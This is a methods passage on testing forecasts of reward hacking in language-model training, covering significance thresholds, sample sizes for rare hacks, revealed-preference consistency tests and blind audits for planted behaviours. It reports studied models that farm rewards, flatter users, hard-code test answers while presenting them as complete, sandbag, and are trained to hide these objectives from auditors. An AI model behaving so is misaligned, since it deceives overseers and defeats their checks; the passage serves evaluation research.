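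A good scoring rule gives less credit to vague forecasts. In one round of *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), six preregistered forecasts each gave a range for how many of ten training runs would farm the reward instead of solving the task. Two were right, but the ranges were often wide, such as 2 to 8. If every count from 0 to 10 had been equally likely, an average of 2.5 of the six would have been right. Readers can work this out only because the paper lists its misses as well as its hits. It also lists a later prediction as unresolved, because 21 of the 30 relevant runs could not be classified.

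*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) made more precise forecasts. Before each of 16 training runs, it predicted either that hacking late in the run would stay below 2 per cent or that it would reach at least 10 per cent. Thirteen predictions were correct. One run ended at 2.19 per cent when the prediction was below 2. The threshold has to be fixed in advance because it would be tempting to round such a result down afterwards.

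### Beating simpler rules

With eight dimensions, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. With four dimensions, no result can be significant on that test, because a perfect order has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck and so does a perfectly reversed one, which together come to about 8 per cent.

Passing the 0.74 threshold may still be weak evidence for the index. Suppose the evaluation covers five of the eight dimensions, and the other three turn out worst. A forecaster who knows only which dimensions are covered could rank the uncovered ones as worst and order the dimensions at random within each group. This gives an average correlation of 0.71 and passes the threshold 46 per cent of the time. Showing that the reward weights add something requires the index to put the covered dimensions in the right order, and with five of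 them, only a perfect order is statistically significant.

Testing is more efficient in cases where the rival rules disagree. Lyu and colleagues designed their six runs with two planted exploits this way. In four runs, the judge accepted the exploit with the higher exposure less often than the other exploit. In the other two, the policy produced it less often. Exposure and a simpler rule therefore made opposite predictions in every run, and exposure was right each time. Across these and the 12 earlier runs with exploitation, exposure was right and the judge's acceptance rate was wrong in ten runs, and the reverse was true in none.

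Another useful comparison is with random warnings that resemble the real ones. Rajan found that models passed tasks his audit marked as hackable 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Random sets of tasks with similar difficulty and size of fix almost never produced such a large gap. But when Rajan also matched the random sets on whether the attacking model could pass the task at all, they produced a gap at least as large about 9 per cent of the time. Most of the gap therefore reflected which tasks were passable rather than which were hackable. Combining the results of three attacks gave stronger evidence, because random sets then did as well only 1.4 per cent of the time.

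The ranking observed in the developer's last model is also a useful baseline, and it is hard to beat if the reward has hardly changed. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for instance, did no better overall than assuming that the old rates would continue.

### How many rewards, runs and answers

A researcher can test the ordering of covered dimensions by using several faulty rewards, each with weights assigned at random. If the index had no predictive value, the correlation for five dimensions would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over ten rewards reduces the standard deviation to 0.16, so an average correlation of about 0.31 would be significant.

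Repeating runs on the same reward with different random seeds measures the outcome of one prediction more precisely, but doesn't test another prediction. Because their main runs shared three starting policies, Lyu and colleagues also count their results by starting policy, including those from the two-exploit runs. Predictions based on exposure were right about every first exploit for all nine starting policies, compared with four for predictions based on the policy's own habits and two for those based on the judge's acceptance rate. Rajan similarly notes that the gap in his audit appeared in 130 of 134 models, but all the models attempted the same 49 tasks, so these are not 130 separate confirmations.

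Each reward still needs several runs, because results vary from one training run to the next. Suppose a quality rating has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs and 1 point between answers within a run. One run with 200 graded answers gives a standard error of 0.31. Grading 10,000 answers from that run lowers it only to 0.30, whereas grading 200 answers from each of five runs lowers it to 0.14. Comparing one half of the runs with the other shows how well any forecast could be expected to do. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, even real runs predicted repeat runs imperfectly, so a modest score may reflect noisy outcomes rather than a poor forecast.

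Predictions of rare behaviour need many more answers. If n independent trials produce no hacks, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, or the 0.3 per cent given earlier for 1,000 trials. A behaviour that occurs 35 times per 100,000 replies, about the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, would be entirely absent from a sample of 1,000 about 70 per cent of the time, and from a sample of 10,000 about 3 per cent of the time. Seeing a behaviour once is also not the same as measuring it. To estimate this rate to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction, an assessor would need about 23 cases, or some 67,000 replies.

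### Changing one thing at a time

A ranking can be right for the wrong reason, so the better test of the theory is to change one of its quantities and see whether quality moves as predicted. The earlier worked example had true weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for agreeableness and 0.3 for sourcing, reward weights of 0.4, 0.6 and zero, and a λ of 0.5. With the same production function, the theory predicts these changes in quality:

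| Change | Accuracy | Agreeableness | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reward for agreeableness from 0.6 to 0.2 | +21% | −40% | +21% |
| Reward sourcing with a weight of 0.3 | −8% | −8% | +84% |
| Double the effort budget | +41% | +41% | +41% |

Almost any theory predicts that agreeableness will fall when it is rewarded less. The predicted rise in sourcing is a more informative test, because the reward for sourcing stays the same. That prediction assumes that all the dimensions draw on one budget, so the assumption would be in doubt if sourcing did not improve. However, the training method could raise sourcing even if the assumption is false. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, so reducing the weight on agreeableness can strengthen the effect of the other rewards. The researcher should switch this rescaling off for the test.

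A limit on reasoning tokens can serve as a rough stand-in for the budget. With this production function, extra budget should improve every dimension by the same proportion. If only the covered dimensions improve, that would fit Wang and Huang's further assumption that a grader captures less of the work as the model becomes more capable, though a different production function could also explain it.

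The effect of changing the number of tools is harder to interpret. A model with fifty tools may neglect unmeasured qualities because nobody rewards them, or because having so many tools confuses it. To separate the two explanations, evaluators can give the same tools and tasks to an untrained copy of the model. Confusion should affect both copies, while the effect of the reward should appear only in the trained one.

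All these predictions need a value for λ. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a trained model keeps its habits when nobody is grading, so this comparison may mostly measure how the model reacts to being watched. The experiment with two rewards offers another way. In the worked example, sourcing has 50 per cent of the quality it would have under the true reward, and accuracy has 89 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.56, which should equal the ratio of their indices:

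(1 − λ) / (1 − 0.2λ) = 0.56

Solving for λ gives about 0.5. The researcher can estimate λ from one faulty reward and keep it fixed when predicting the results of the others. If each reward needs a different λ, the formula can only be fitted to results that are already known.

### Whether any objective fits

To check that some stable objective could explain a model's behaviour, as their theory assumes, Wang and Huang propose the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a consistency test from economics. Suppose a consumer buys the bundle xₜ at prices pₜ. The purchase reveals a preference for xₜ over another bundle xₛ if the consumer could have afforded xₛ at the time:

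pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ

Preferences can also form chains, such as from A to B and from B to C. GARP requires that if a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ, then xₜ was not strictly cheaper than xₛ when the consumer bought xₛ. Afriat's theorem (1967) states that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved objective could explain all of them.

For a language model, the goods can be checks on its own work. Suppose a model can use 1,000 tokens per task. In the first task, checking a fact takes 100 tokens and checking a source takes 200, and the model checks two facts and four sources. In the second task, these amounts are reversed, and the model checks four facts and two sources. In each task, the other combination would have taken only 800 tokens. The first choice therefore implies that the model prefers the first combination, and the second implies the opposite, so no stable objective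 explains both.

Economists measure the size of such violations with the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 for consistent choices. It is 0.8 in this example because the contradiction disappears only if one ignores savings of up to a fifth of the budget. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if one combination costs exactly as much as another, so an assessor should report both the index and whether the choices satisfy GARP.

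The test can also be too easy to pass. If the token limit changes but the relative prices don't, a model that always spends its whole budget can't violate GARP, however erratic its choices, so relative prices have to vary enough for the budgets to cross. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used 25 decisions in each area it studied. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also ran 100 simulated agents that chose at random, to confirm that 25 decisions were enough to expose inconsistency. Of the four language models it tested, Qwen was more consistent than human subjects in choices about sharing with others, and Llama was less consistent than human subjects in choices about risk.

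These experiments asked models to divide up money or similar goods, which may have little to do with how a model divides its effort when writing an answer. Passing the test would also be weak support for the index, because even a model that put all its effort into formatting would be perfectly consistent. GARP can show that no single objective fits a model's behaviour, but it can't show that the objective is Wang and Huang's mixture of reward and true value.

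### Blind searches for planted flaws

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether human assessors could find a flaw planted in a language model. They trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, and then trained it not to reveal this. Four separate teams looked for the flaw without knowing what it was, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. An outside assessor who receives only a finished model also lacks that access.

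People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later versions use AI investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models. Several are close to reward hacking, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, and hard-coding answers to tests while presenting the code as a complete solution. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and submitted ten guesses. It found the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the examined model to continue.

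Success depended even more on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate over all tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest kind, which had learned it from examples and had been trained more effectively not to confess. A success rate on planted flaws is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate on flaws that arise in ordinary training. Finding evidence was easier than interpreting it. In the model that hard-coded answers, one tool identified features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

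Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and a run succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, so false alarms don't lower the score. An exercise should also include models with no planted behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this for models that hide their abilities in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The searching team at first caught one of the two models that were hiding abilities, but also wrongly flagged all three that were not.

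These exercises test whether an assessor can find a flaw in a finished model, but a small change would make them test a forecast. One researcher secretly picks one of eight dimensions at random and changes its reward weight. An assessor measures the reward model, names the dimension and predicts which way the policy will move. A third person then trains the policy and has it graded. The measurement failed if the assessor names the wrong dimension, and the theory failed if the assessor names the right one but the policy doesn't move as predicted. An assessor who guessed at random would have a 1 in 512 chance of naming the right dimension in all three of three trials.

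### When the developer acts on the warning

A prediction is usually hard to test once the developer has acted on it. Suppose an assessor predicts that a model will neglect its sources, the developer adds a reward for good sourcing, and the released model cites its sources properly. This result doesn't show whether the added reward prevented the problem or the prediction was wrong.

Checking only the warnings that the developer ignored gives a biased estimate of how often an assessor is right. Suppose six of ten warnings are correct, and the developer fixes the problems described in the five most convincing, all of them correct. Only one of the other five comes true, so the assessor appears to be right 20 per cent of the time instead of 60.

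One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before the repair and run the planned tests on that. This is easy when the forecast is about a finished model, but a frozen copy can't show what further training would have done. In one experiment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, calculations on a frozen model predicted that hacking would stay below 10 per cent if training continued, but it rose to 40.5 per cent. To test a forecast about training, the developer has to train another copy with the original reward, which may be practical only on a small scale.

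Another remedy is to train a small replica and repair a random half of the flagged dimensions. Because the half is random, the unrepaired dimensions are a fair sample of all those flagged. If the warnings are right, the unrepaired dimensions should do worse than dimensions the assessor did not flag. Comparing them with the repaired half separately tests whether the repairs work. With eight flagged dimensions, there are 70 ways to choose four to repair, so if all four repaired dimensions improved more than all four unrepaired ones, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 70.

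The two halves are not fully independent. In the worked example, rewarding sourcing lowered the quality of the other dimensions by 8 per cent. Repairing some dimensions can therefore make the unrepaired ones look worse than they otherwise would, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. Training one more replica with no repairs shows how large this effect is. For graders with known exploits, evaluators can similarly compare training on flawed tests with training on repaired ones. The effect may be small. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on whether leaky tests harm training on basic Python problems, which found a difference of 0.20 points on held-out problems.

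An assessor can also record one forecast for the unrepaired system and another for the repaired one, and then check at least one of them whether or not the developer makes the repair. Lyu and colleagues did this when they repeated four runs with one exploit blocked. In two of those runs, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, which an audit of the judge alone would have ranked first. As they had predicted, the policy took up the same exploit as in the original runs.
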